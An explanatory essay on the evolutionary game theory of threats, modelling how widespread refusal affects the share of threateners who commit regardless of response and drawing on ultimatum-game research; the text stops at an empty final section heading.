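# How widespread refusal of threats changes the population of threateners

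## What does it mean for refusal to change who makes threats?

A threat here means a demand backed by a harm that the threatener would also suffer from inflicting. Union members who threaten a long strike over a few cents an hour lose wages if they strike, and a kidnapper who kills a hostage loses the chance of a ransom. The term also covers demands from people who would make them whatever the target (the party facing the demand) did. Because carrying out a threat hurts the threatener too, the usual advice to targets is to refuse and to be known for refusing.

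Refusing threats deters threateners who foresee the refusal, because they expect to lose by threatening. But some threateners threaten everybody without predicting the response, and carry out the threat whenever a target refuses. A reputation for refusing cannot deter them, so the refuser suffers the harm, which is usually worse than giving in would have been. Refusal might still make such threateners rarer over time. Those who lose each time they threaten may give up or run out of money, and newcomers will have little reason to copy them. Most of the benefit would then go to later targets rather than to the earlier ones who were harmed for refusing.

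In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling advised targets that obstinacy can deter a threat, and that genuine obstinacy may work better than pretense because it is more convincing. But if it fails to convince and the threatener commits anyway, both sides lose. The target has to display obstinacy before the threatener commits, because afterwards it can no longer affect that decision. Schelling also imagined two people bargaining by post with offers that become binding when signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both stuck with incompatible positions. The party known to be unreachable by messages can have the advantage, since news of the other's commitment can't deter them. A threatener who ignores predictions is unreachable in much the same way.

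The second half, about populations, came up in a forum discussion of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a post by Nate Soares criticising a standard theory of rational choice. One commenter argued that ignoring extortion prevents it by making it pointless. Another replied that this works only if the extortioner cares about the chance of success, and that an extortioner does best not to care. The second commenter also thought that ransomware gangs probably can't work out the chance beforehand anyway. The response was that extorting regardless of the odds pays only where success was already fairly likely, because an unconditional extortioner among agents who mostly refuse starts a war and loses it. A commenter agreed and added that the same happens to an unconditional refuser among unconditional extortioners.

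Both of these last remarks are correct, and they do not settle anything between them. Each holds one side of the population fixed and asks how a stranger would fare in it. If both sides can change, the outcome depends on which changes first and how fast, and on what keeps bringing in new extortioners. (Whether it is rational to refuse someone who was never responding to you is a separate dispute among decision theorists.)

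### The types and their payoffs

A *selective threatener* predicts how targets will respond and threatens only those who will yield. A *blind committer* threatens every target, however likely they are to refuse, and carries out the threat if they do. A *bluffer* makes threats but does nothing when the target refuses. The population of threateners also includes people who could threaten but never do. Among targets, a *refuser* never gives in and a *yielder* always does. Most real people and organisations are less consistent than this, but pure types make the arithmetic possible.

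Threateners can be blind for different reasons. A criminal who sends the same demand to ten thousand addresses cannot tell who will pay. Another threatener could find out but chooses not to, because knowing would let refusers deter the threat. A third may want to hurt the target and treat payment as a bonus. All three count as blind committers here because they treat a refuser the same way and suffer the same material loss.

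The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a study. If a threat succeeds, the threatener gains G = 2 and the target loses L = 2. If the threatener carries out a threat, the threatener loses c = 3 and the target loses D = 6. Both get 0 if there is no threat or if a bluffer backs down. The threatener loses nothing just by making a demand, and the selective threatener never misjudges a target. Each cell gives the threatener's payoff first, then the target's.

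| Threatener | Target is a yielder | Target is a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Never threatens | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Selective threatener | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Bluffer | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Blind committer | 2, −2 | −3, −6 |

The forum exchange is in the bottom row. A blind committer loses 3 per encounter with a refuser, while someone who never threatens loses nothing. A refuser loses 6 per encounter with a blind committer, while a yielder loses 2. Blind committers therefore do well if everyone yields and badly if everyone refuses. The *refusal threshold*, between these extremes, is the share of refusers above which blind committers earn less than those who never threaten.

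In the table, the blind committer never does better than the bluffer. Both collect 2 from a yielder, but only the blind committer loses anything when a target refuses. If every target were a pure refuser or a pure yielder, nobody would have a material reason to carry out a threat. But the table leaves out targets who give in only when they believe the threat. A known bluffer gets nothing from them, while someone who will certainly carry out the threat collects.

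### Commitment as a trait

In Schelling's account, a person who threatens something mutually harmful has no incentive to do it, before or after, but does have an incentive to be bound to do it, because the target responds to the belief that the harm will follow. If the belief is strong enough, the harm never has to happen. Schelling's example is a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10; he is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The economists Hirshleifer (1984), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, looked inside the person for what does the binding. In Frank's model, people's tastes are shaped by how well they bind people to acts that will later look unattractive. For threats, the obvious candidate is anger. *Robert Frank's Passions Within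 Reason* (Collins 2012) summarises Frank's later book as saying that anger prompts people to punish a cheat regardless of the harm to themselves. Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, compared such passions to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which goes off automatically and which nobody can switch off.

Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, explain that acting on a commitment lowers fitness, but having the commitment can raise fitness by changing how others behave. They use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If they are dividing 4 euros in whole euros, a responder who will accept any positive amount can expect 1 euro at most. A responder known to reject anything under 2 euros gets 2, because a proposer who wants money will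 offer that much. This mechanism doesn't require kinship or repeated meetings, and they note that even commitments that damage the common good can evolve.

All this depends on other people being able to tell who has the commitment, and some experimental evidence suggests that they look for signs of it. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online ultimatum game over one dollar in which the responder, played by a trained actress, first sent a written demand and a short video of her face. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded half, which people find believable anyway, her expression made no difference. So the anger seems to have worked by making a doubtful threat believable. However, the stakes were tiny, and the result shows how people read an angry face, not that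 anger evolved for this purpose. Pinker adds that if real rage is useful, faked rage is too, and it carries less risk. Once fakes become common, people call each other's bluffs, and the display stops working for everyone unless it is hard to counterfeit.

Refusers are also committed. When a threat is certain to be carried out, they lose 6 by refusing, though they would have lost only 2 by giving in. This disposition benefits them only by influencing threateners who take it into account, and blind committers do not. Two parties whose dispositions each evolved to make the other back down can therefore meet with neither able to back down, as with Schelling's letters.

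### How types become common or rare

"Evolution" here covers more than inheritance. Types also spread when people copy whoever seems to be doing well, when they learn from their own results, and when new organisations replace failed ones. A gang that earns nothing and dissolves leaves the population, just as an animal does when it dies without offspring. The mathematics of these processes is often the same, but the interpretation matters. Akdeniz and Van Veelen object to models in which people imitate high earners yet go on for generations making mistakes that only slightly reduce their payoffs. Their reason is that people are fairly good at understanding incentives. Subjects who reject a low offer in the laboratory, for example, know that it costs them money.

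In models of *indirect evolution*, preferences or commitments determine behaviour, and the material results of that behaviour determine which preferences or commitments spread. A vengeful person may enjoy revenge, but whether vengefulness spreads depends only on what it gains or loses in money, safety or offspring. In *The Affections and the Passions*, Hirshleifer (1993) makes material success a condition of survival for any emotional type that competes with coolly self-interested ones. In one of his examples, a player whose friendliness or hostility depends on how others act loses that competition unless it is likely enough to recognise a selfish opponent.

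The payoff of a type usually depends on how common the other types are. The classic case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* retells, is R. A. Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio: when females outnumber males, males have the higher fitness, and the other way round, so the ratio settles at equal numbers. *Replicator dynamics* is the simplest rule for following such changes. A type's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average of its own population. If x is the share, f the type's payoff and f̄ the average, then

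rate of change of x = x × (f − f̄).

Suppose that a tenth of the threatener population are blind committers, the rest never threaten, and every target refuses. Blind committers earn −3, which is 2.7 below the population average of −0.3. If a point of payoff is worth one per cent of growth per round, their share drops from 10% to 9.73% in the first round. If every target had yielded, it would have risen to 10.18%. Their share depends on how their payoff compares with that of other threateners, so the 6 that each refuser loses does not affect this calculation. That loss matters in the target population, where refusers compete with yielders.

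The replicator rule only changes the shares of types that already exist. It cannot create a blind committer, and it never quite removes the type, because a share that shrinks by a fraction each round never reaches zero. The model therefore also needs an *entry rate*, the rate at which new members of a type appear through mutation, error, experiment or design, regardless of how well the type does. If one new threatener in a thousand is a blind committer by accident, some will always be around even if every one of them loses. The *residue* is the share that remains when refusal is universal. Its size depends on how often the type appears and how much it loses. Akdeniz and Van Veelen describe the same balance in the ultimatum game, where mildly harmful mutations linger longer than seriously harmful ones.

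A population state is *evolutionarily stable* if a small group of newcomers of another type cannot invade it. John Maynard Smith, a biologist, introduced the underlying idea in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Where all targets refuse, for instance, a population of people who never threaten keeps out blind committers, because each newcomer loses 3 in an encounter where a non-threatener loses nothing. It does not keep out bluffers, who earn 0 among refusers, just as non-threateners do. When payoffs are equal or nearly so, the types' shares of the population change by chance, which is called *drift*. Drift can also happen among the targets. If nobody makes threats, refusers and yielders both earn 0, so one type can replace the other by chance.

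## Does refusal drive blind committers out, and how fast?

Refusal makes blind committers rarer if enough targets refuse and if carrying out a threat costs enough. A small model puts figures on both conditions. It has only blind committers and non-threateners on one side and only refusers and yielders on the other, and they meet at random. The share of refusers, r, stays fixed. (Refusal may not last once threats are rare, but that is a separate problem.)

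A blind committer gains G from each yielder and loses c on each refuser. The average earnings per encounter are therefore

(1 − r)G − rc.

With the earlier figures, G = 2 and c = 3, this comes to 2 − 5r. Non-threateners earn 0, so blind committers do worse than them once r exceeds

G / (G + c) = 2/5 = 0.4.

This is the refusal threshold, well short of universal refusal. If half the targets refuse, blind committers lose an average of 0.5 per encounter, even though the other half still give in.

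The threshold depends on how much an extortionist gains when a target gives in, compared with what they lose by carrying out a threat. An extortionist whose gain is a hundred times that loss stays ahead until about 99% of targets refuse. The threshold is lower if making a demand also involves a loss. For example, a loss of 0.5 per demand lowers it from 40% to 30%. The harm to the target doesn't affect the threshold, so a devastating threat is no easier to drive out than a mild one if the threatener would lose the same amount by carrying out either.

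### How fast the share falls

Let b be the share of blind committers among threateners. The replicator rule becomes

rate of change of b = b(1 − b) × [(1 − r)G − rc].

Hofbauer and Sigmund's (2003) survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* gives this form for any two competing types and shows that it can arise from imitation. People occasionally compare themselves with someone picked at random and, if that person is doing better, copy them with a probability proportional to the difference. A blind committer therefore has to come across a non-threatener to find anyone better to copy, so change is slow while nearly everyone is a blind committer.

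If every target refuses, the bracket equals −c, and the odds of meeting a blind committer, b/(1 − b), fall as exp(−ct), where t is time. When their share falls from 30% to 1%, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.0101, a factor of about 42.4. With c = 3, this takes ln(42.4)/3 ≈ 1.25 units of time. One unit is the time in which an advantage of one point multiplies a type's odds by e, about 2.7. If a point adds one per cent of growth per round, as in the earlier example, a unit is about 100 rounds and the decline takes roughly 125.

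### What targets lose in the meantime

During the decline, refusers suffer the harm D whenever they meet a blind committer. Suppose that each target has one encounter per unit of time, so that the average loss is Db per unit. For b to fall by a small amount db takes a time of db / [cb(1 − b)], during which a target loses (D/c) × db / (1 − b). Adding this up from the starting share b₀ down to zero gives a total loss per target of

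−(D/c) × ln(1 − b₀).

For b₀ = 0.3 and D = 6, each refuser loses 0.71 in total. If all targets yielded instead, blind committers would take over, and each target's loss would approach 2 per unit of time and stay there. Refusers lose more at first, because a carried-out threat does three times as much harm as yielding, but the cumulative losses are equal after about 0.66 units. By 1.25 units, when blind committers are down to 1%, each refuser has lost 0.69, whereas each target would have lost 1.47 if all had yielded.

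The losses from refusal depend heavily on the initial share of blind committers. If 99% of threateners are blind committers when refusal begins, the total loss is 9.2 instead of 0.71, and refusal takes about 4.6 units of time to become the policy with the smaller loss. Losses also grow with the number of threats that people make before failure changes their behaviour. If there is an encounter in every round and each unit of time contains 100 rounds, the loss of 0.71 becomes 71, or about twelve carried-out threats per target. The losses from yielding grow in the same proportion, so the comparison between the policies doesn't change, but a real target may not survive twelve carried-out threats.

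Partial refusal also drives out blind committers, but with a drawback. The table again starts with blind committers at 30%, and its last column averages over refusers and yielders for their whole decline.

| Share of targets who refuse | Time for blind committers to fall to 1% | Total loss per target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 2.85 |
| 60% | 3.75 | 1.57 |
| 80% | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1.25 | 0.71 |

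Each additional refuser suffers a harm of 6 where a yielder would have lost 2, but the average loss falls because the threats stop sooner. Targets fare worst just above the threshold, where many of them suffer carried-out threats while the number of blind committers barely falls.

These times assume that people imitate others in proportion to how much better those others do. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe other learning rules, and applying them to universal refusal gives quite different figures. Under *best response*, a small fraction of people reconsider at any moment and switch to whatever currently does best. The share of blind committers then falls as exp(−t), however much they lose per threat. Going from 30% to 1% takes 3.4 time units, each now the average time between a person's reconsiderations, and each target loses 1.8 over the whole decline.

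Another rule, the Brown-von Neumann-Nash rule, gives a much slower decline. Under it, people switch to an option faster the more its payoff exceeds the population's current average. As blind committers get rarer, that average rises towards what non-threateners earn, so the remaining committers switch more slowly. The same drop takes 32 units of time, by which point each target has lost 6.8, and this total keeps growing slowly without limit.

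So the direction of change is much more certain than its speed. When all targets refuse, never threatening by itself always does better than blind commitment. This rules out the exception Hofbauer and Sigmund warn about, where under some imitation rules a type can survive even though a mixture of other types always does better. But the figure of 0.71 assumes one learning rule, and people who are slow to notice that they are losing would do far more damage.

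### Why some remain

So far no new blind committers have appeared. Now let the entry rate be m, so that in each unit of time a fraction m of non-threateners become blind committers. Under universal refusal,

rate of change of b = −cb(1 − b) + m(1 − b) = (1 − b)(m − cb).

The share of blind committers, b, stops changing when b = m/c. Above that level, losses exceed arrivals and the share falls, while below it the share rises. With m = 0.03 and c = 3, the share settles at 1%. That value of m means three in every ten thousand non-threateners turn to blind commitment each round. Geneticists use the same formula for harmful mutations, which settle at a frequency of roughly the mutation rate divided by the damage to fitness.

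If 1% of encounters are still with blind committers, a target loses an average of 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 per encounter, all of it from carried-out threats, since nobody yields. That is much less than the 2 per encounter that targets would eventually lose if they all yielded, but the loss never ends, and it falls entirely on the few who meet a blind committer.

When there are few threateners, the remaining share of blind committers is an average over time. With twenty threateners, a 1% share means there is usually no blind committer, and about a fifth of the time there is one. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* gives the general rule that chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the population's size, so the smooth equation is accurate only when there are many threateners.

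The residue formula agrees with the general equations. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (Bauer, Broom and Alonso, 2019) adds mutation to the replicator rule for several interacting populations. If mutation runs only from non-threateners to blind committers, the paper's equation reduces to the one above. If it runs at 0.03 in both directions, so that some blind committers also give up at random, the residue is 0.99% instead of 1%. The constant immigration term that Hofbauer and Sigmund add to the replicator rule also gives 0.99%.

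Bauer and colleagues also prove that a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who switched strategies would do strictly worse, moves only slightly under a little mutation and remains stable. Threateners meet that condition while everybody refuses, but targets don't, because refusers and yielders earn the same when nobody threatens. The theorem therefore supports the residue formula only while something else keeps targets refusing.

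A population can settle with some blind committers still in it, even though they always lose and each would do better to stop. Many do stop, but others replace them at the same rate. *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games* (2019) points out that a population with mutation can come to rest in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, so some members could still gain by switching.

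The residue is proportional to m, but it is harder to say how large m is in practice. According to *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, much of the theory has concentrated on low mutation rates, where new strategies rarely appear. People in experiments seem to switch strategies more often. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports that players choosing between cooperating and defecting sometimes switched even when all four of their neighbours were doing what they had been doing, so they had nobody different to copy. This switching became less frequent over time but stayed substantial. The rates don't carry over directly, because the games involved no threats and players risk little by switching in a laboratory. Still, an m of 0.3 would not be absurd, and it would leave a residue of 10%.

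The source of newcomers also matters. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) revisits two classic models of cooperation without the usual assumption that every type is equally likely to turn into every other. Reasonable alternatives to that assumption led to less cooperation. In the threat model, the result depends on how readily blind committers give up for reasons other than their losses. If they do so at a rate of 3 per unit of time, perhaps because their anger passes, their remaining share halves to 0.5%.

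### When carrying out a threat is cheap or enjoyable

The residue grows as threateners lose less by carrying out their threats, because c is in the denominator. The table keeps m = 0.03, G = 2 and D = 6, and its last two columns assume that everyone refuses.

| Cost of carrying out a threat (c) | Refusal threshold | Residue | Target's loss per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 1% | 0.06 |
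| 1 | 0.67 | 3% | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 30% | 1.80 |
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 100% | 6.00 |

Once c is no greater than m, newcomers arrive faster than losses can remove them, and every threatener ends up a blind committer. Universal refusal becomes a bad policy well before that. The loss per encounter under refusal is Dm/c, and under universal yielding it is eventually L = 2. Refusal is therefore better in the long run only if

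c > Dm / L = 0.09.

Below 0.09, targets who all refuse forever are worse off than targets who all pay forever, at least if the demands don't grow once payment is certain. The size of the harm affects this comparison, though it didn't affect the threshold. The worst threats for a population of refusers are those that do great damage and are easy to carry out, such as deleting somebody's files or publishing their secrets.

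The formula m/c assumes that people take up blind commitment at the same rate however much they lose by it. If they are more careful when they have more to lose, the residue depends on c differently. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a *logit* rule, under which people usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the difference between the options is smaller. If people are just error-prone enough to leave blind committers at 1% of the population when c = 3, the residue is 18% at c = 1, compared with 3% in the table, and 50% at c = 0. Threats with a moderately low c may therefore be harder to get rid of than m/c suggests.

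If blind committers lose nothing by carrying out a threat, refusal no longer selects against them. Their share of the population drifts, and any one-way entry into the group raises it. If they gain from carrying out threats, c is negative and they spread even when everybody refuses. With a gain of 0.5, for example, the formula for the refusal threshold gives 133%, which is more than the whole population.

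Threateners who enjoy hurting people who refuse are a more complicated case than those who gain materially from it. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spiteful acts, which leave both parties worse off, as rare in animals but surprisingly common in humans, so such threateners are plausible. Whether their pleasure protects them from selection depends on how types spread. If threateners decide whether to continue by how satisfied they are, a pleasure worth 3 cancels a loss of 3, and refusal gives them no reason to stop. But if gangs disappear when they run out of money, those that enjoy the work still lose 3 per refusal and go bankrupt as fast as those that hate it. Refusal can therefore still drive out sadists who depend on the income from threats, but not those with other money.

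### Other ways to survive

Other income is probably the most common reason a threatener can keep losing. If all threateners receive the same extra income, the replicator rule doesn't change, because only differences in payoff count. But a sponsor that wants the targets harmed may pay only those who carry out their threats. A subsidy of 2.7 for each carried-out threat reduces the net cost from 3 to 0.3, and the residue rises from 1% to 10%. Much the same happens if extortion is a small part of a larger business. If only a tenth of the losses affects whether the business survives or others copy it, the effective cost is again 0.3, and the decline from 30% that took 1.25 units can't go below 10%.

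Blind committers can also survive in pockets of yielders. Suppose that nine targets in ten refuse. If everyone mixes, a blind committer loses 2.5 per encounter. But if the yielders live or do business together and have their own threateners, those threateners meet no refusal, and blind committers take over there. Some of them then move out, or people elsewhere copy their methods without noticing that the victims were different. Both affect the rest of the population in the same way as the entry rate m. Refusal therefore has to exceed the threshold in each separate group, which a high average doesn't guarantee.

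However, clustering doesn't always favour the aggressor. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, studied "extortion" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. An extortioner in this game plays to secure a fixed multiple of the other player's gains, which is different from making a threat. Extortioners and cheats gathered into patches, which allowed cooperators to prevail even when cheating was very tempting. Under two common learning rules, though, the results matched those already known. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, found conditions that do favour aggressors. In their model, people can come to harm others at a cost to themselves when their connections change along with their behaviour. Neither model includes people who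 refuse threats, so the two show only that the random mixing assumed above can affect the results.

Finally, harming a refuser can pay if the refuser is a competitor. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, modelled animals that compete for the same limited resources. In a group of N competitors, harming another at random pays if

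harm / (N − 1) > cost,

because the harmer gets a share of whatever the victim can no longer take. With a harm of 6 and a cost of 3, this is true only when N = 2. With a cost of 0.3, it is true for groups of up to 20. Patel and colleagues argue that such behaviour is selfish and that earlier work was wrong to call it spiteful, since the harmer comes out ahead. N is the number of local competitors and not the size of the species, so it can be small even when the animal is common. Male fig wasps, for example, compete for the females inside a single fig.

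Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found a similar effect of population size on extortion in the repeated game. Within a single population, extortioners persisted only when there were about ten players or fewer, because in so small a group a player can succeed by outscoring its opponent, even if its own payoff is low. This doesn't apply to most threats, because most targets are not the threatener's rivals. But two firms that share a market are like a population of two, and a firm that carries out a threat may gain enough from its rival's loss to make up for its own.

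## Once threats are rare, does refusal itself last?

So far the share of refusers has stayed fixed while the threateners changed. But targets learn as well, and if every threat comes from a blind committer, they have no material reason to go on refusing. Refusal never pays better than yielding, and every time somebody makes a threat it costs the target 4 more (6 instead of 2). Refusers do make blind committers rarer, but yielders benefit from that just as much. (Selective threateners, who leave refusers alone, would reverse the comparison.)

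Suppose that targets copy one another under the replicator rule, at the same speed as threateners do. The share of refusers then changes as

rate of change of r = −(D − L) × b × r(1 − r).

This is never positive, so the share of targets who refuse can only hold steady or decline. For refusal to last, blind committers have to disappear before too many targets stop refusing, and starting with just over the 40% threshold of refusers is no longer enough. If 30% of threateners are blind committers at first and no new ones appear, about 76% of targets have to refuse at the outset. If 70% refuse at first, blind committers fall from 30% to 11% of threateners, but by then only 40% of targets still refuse, and blind committers multiply again until they take over. If 80% refuse at first, blind committers die out, and 62% of targets still refuse at the end.

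If new blind committers keep arriving, refusers always have a reason to switch to yielding. At the residue of 1%, switching raises a target's payoff by an average of 0.04 per encounter, and nothing in the model offsets this small gain. If 99% of targets refuse at first, the share falls to 60% in about 85 units of time, or 8,500 rounds at the earlier rate of 100 rounds per unit. Meanwhile the residue grows from 1% to about 3%, since blind committers now meet more targets who yield. Within about ten more units, nearly every target yields and nearly every threatener is a blind committer. Each target then loses 2 per encounter, compared with 0.06 when all of them refused. Nobody has a reason to start refusing again, because yielding is still the better reply to a blind committer.

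Refusal can also decline by drift if blind committers die out and none appears for a long time. If each target occasionally copies another at random, a population that starts with 99% refusers has a 1 in 60 chance of drifting down to 40% before the yielders die out. New yielders appear from time to time, through forgetfulness or staff turnover, and each time the population runs the risk again. Once refusal has drifted below 40%, a single blind committer who appears by accident will do well, and others will copy.

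### The ultimatum game as a threat game

Evolutionary game theorists have studied the same problem in the ultimatum game. A low offer resembles a threat from someone who cannot back down, because the proposer demands most of the money and, if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) examines whether the refusal of low offers can survive when proposers and responders learn by trial and error.

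Their simplest version has only two offers. It has the same structure as the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a rival decides whether to enter a market and the established store decides whether to start a price war that would hurt both. The proposer's payoff is listed first.

| Proposer | Responder accepts low offers | Responder refuses low offers |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
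| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A proposer who makes a low offer instead of a high one gains 1 if the responder accepts and loses 2 if the responder refuses. The responder loses 1 by accepting the low offer and 2 by refusing it. This is the threat model with G = 1, c = 2, L = 1 and D = 2, so the refusal threshold is one third. Proposers who make low offers to everyone are the blind committers.

Without noise, a population with only high offers and more than a third refusers stays close to where it is after a small disturbance. Gale and colleagues did not think that this was enough. Low offers may have died out altogether in such a population, which would artificially relieve refusers of any pressure to give in. They therefore added noise that keeps bringing every strategy back. With b as the share of proposers who make low offers, r as the share of refusers, and small amounts of noise, their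 equations become

rate of change of b = b(1 − b)(1 − 3r) + p(½ − b)

rate of change of r = −b × r(1 − r) + q(½ − r).

Random choices, or noise, among proposers bring back low offers, and responders who receive them learn to accept them. Noise among responders moves the share who refuse towards a half, because people who choose at random refuse half the time. With enough of this noise, more than a third of responders refuse, so low offers earn proposers less than higher ones.

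If the ratio q/p is below 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, the population ends up with low offers that nearly everyone accepts. Above 5.8, there is also a stable state in which almost all offers are high and between 41% and 50% of responders would refuse a low one. Because only the ratio matters, even tiny amounts of noise can sustain refusal, but only if deterring low offers doesn't require a majority of responders to refuse them. Gale and colleagues point out that if a proposer earned 5 instead of 3 from an accepted low offer, evenly split noise could never sustain high offers, because the refusal threshold would then be 60%.

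With the payoffs used earlier for threats (G = 2, c = 3, L = 2 and D = 6), the critical ratio is about 40. Refusers give in faster, because refusing leaves them 4 worse off than yielding instead of 1, and the 40% threshold is closer to a half. Targets would have to be about forty times as erratic as threateners, which seems a lot to rely on.

### Forty possible offers

In the full version, the two players divide a pie of 40 units. The proposer offers a whole number from 1 to 40, and the responder accepts only offers that meet a set minimum. Every pair in which the offer equals the minimum is a Nash equilibrium, so there are forty of them. Only one, an offer of 1 with a minimum of 1, is *subgame-perfect*, meaning that it does not depend on either player being willing to do something that would hurt them when the time comes. Traditional game theory predicts that outcome.

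If xᵢ is the share of proposers who offer i, πᵢ their average payoff and π̄ the average for all proposers, then

rate of change of xᵢ = (1 − δ) × xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) + δ(1/40 − xᵢ).

Here δ is the share of proposers who mistake the game for another and learn a strategy that doesn't suit it. In the main calculations they are equally likely to pick any of the forty strategies. Responders follow an equation of the same form with their own noise level. Gale and colleagues started both populations with equal shares of every strategy and let the equations run until nothing changed. The table gives the offer that nearly all proposers then made.

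| Noise among proposers | Responder noise 0.1 | Responder noise 0.01 | Responder noise 0.001 | Responder noise 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

When responders are at least ten times as noisy as proposers, they get 9 units, a little over a fifth of the pie. With equal noise they get 7. When they are a hundredth as noisy as proposers, they get 1, as the traditional theory predicts. In all of these final states, nearly all responders accept the usual offer, so almost no proposer meets a refusal.

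A few refusers are enough to keep the offer at 9. A proposer who drops to 8 gains 1 if the responder accepts and loses 31 otherwise, so van Schoor (2025) calculates in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* that only about one responder in 32 needs to insist on 9. The threshold formula from the threat model gives the same answer, with G = 1 and c = 31. This is encouraging for targets who face small demands from people with much to lose, but many extortionists demand more or have less to lose.

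Gale and colleagues also give a reason to expect responders to be noisier than proposers. People pay less attention when their mistakes matter little, and responders who rarely see low offers lose little by having an unsuitable minimum. When the model made noise depend on what was at stake, the offer settled at 9 in all sixteen parameter combinations they report, and responders ended up two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers.

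Targets who seldom face threats probably don't think much about how they would respond, so their responses may well be noisy too. But inattention sustains refusal only if inattentive people often refuse, and someone who has never considered the matter might pay. The kind of error people make also mattered in Gale and colleagues' model, where the final offer fell when responders' errors shifted towards accepting very low offers.

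Starting conditions also matter. In one set of calculations, every responder began with the same minimum. Starting minimums of 1 and 5 led to final offers of 1 and 5, respectively, while higher ones mostly led to an offer of 10. So noise could preserve some refusal, but it did not create refusal in a population that began without any.

Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, treat the problem more generally. Equilibria often form connected sets whose members differ only in what people would do in situations that do not arise. The stability of such a set can depend critically on small disturbances, so Binmore and Samuelson argue that models of learning should include the resulting drift. An earlier version of the paper (1996) gives a sufficient condition for drift to create stable states near one of these sets.

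In the threat model, the states with no threats and more than 40% refusers form such a set. A population with 95% refusers and one with 45% both have no threats, so counting threats would not show how close either is to collapse.

### Does biased noise explain the result?

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object that Gale and colleagues' noise is biased towards higher minimums. A minimum drawn at random from 1 to 40 averages 20.5, while selection favours minimums close to 1, so most errors make responders demand more. On this view, refusal survives mainly because of this bias, and only to a lesser extent because refusing a low offer loses the responder little. Akdeniz and van Veelen do not consider biased errors a good explanation of why people refuse unfair offers, and they maintain the criticism in the published version (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2023).

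Akdeniz and van Veelen make the same objection to a 2013 model by David Rand and colleagues. In that model, 100 individuals all play one another in both roles, with offers and minimums anywhere between 0 and 1. Individuals who earn more have more offspring, and a mutant gets a new offer and a new minimum at random from the whole range. When Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these random draws with local mutation, which changes an offer or a minimum by at most 0.1, average offers and minimums fell considerably.

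The model reached the averages seen in laboratories only when selection was very weak. Payoffs then hardly matter, and the averages approach 0.5 because that is the middle of the range. The model also stops resembling real populations, because offers and minimums drift almost independently, so the average offer is below the average minimum nearly half the time. Under stronger selection, the averages stayed below laboratory levels even when every newborn was a mutant.

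Local mutation had a similar effect in Gale and colleagues' model, where much more of it was needed to produce the same average offers. The paper's illustrations use a mutation rate of 0.15 when mutants are drawn from the whole range and 0.75 when they are local. Akdeniz and van Veelen also found that at low mutation rates the model has several stable outcomes for the same parameters, so how much refusal survives depends on the population's history.

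Akdeniz and van Veelen's comparison with laboratory data may be more damaging. In all these models refusing can only lose money, so the most common minimum acceptable offer should be 0, and each higher minimum should be rarer than the one below it. The two researchers pooled eight studies in which responders stated in advance what they would accept. More responders set a minimum between a quarter and a half of the money than set one below a quarter. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that being a refuser must have some benefit that these models omit, and they suggest that proposers can sometimes recognise refusers. So human refusal probably does not depend on noise alone. But being recognised as a refuser does not help a target when the threatener ignores what they know about the target.

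Van Schoor disputes that bias works as simply as Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest. In one test, proposers, responders or both had a "norm" of 20, an even split, which they adopted in slightly more than half of their errors. With noise of 0.1 on both sides and no norm, the final offer was 7. When only responders had the norm, their errors were as tough on average as before, yet the offer fell to 6. It rose to 9 when only proposers had the norm, and stayed at 7 when both did.

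Responders who insist on 20 get nothing when everyone offers 7, so they soon change their minds. Errors then produce fewer responders whose minimum is exactly 7, and those are the people who stop proposers from offering 6. When van Schoor made errors more likely to produce a minimum of 8, an offer of 8 became stable. The stability of the usual offer therefore depends on whether errors keep producing people who would refuse a slightly worse one.

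In the two-type threat model, a target either refuses or yields. Selection never favours refusers, so they can last only if something else keeps producing them. That is a weakness in the model as an explanation of human fairness, but it also means that anyone trying to keep refusal going has to supply a source of new refusers.

### Erosion in small populations

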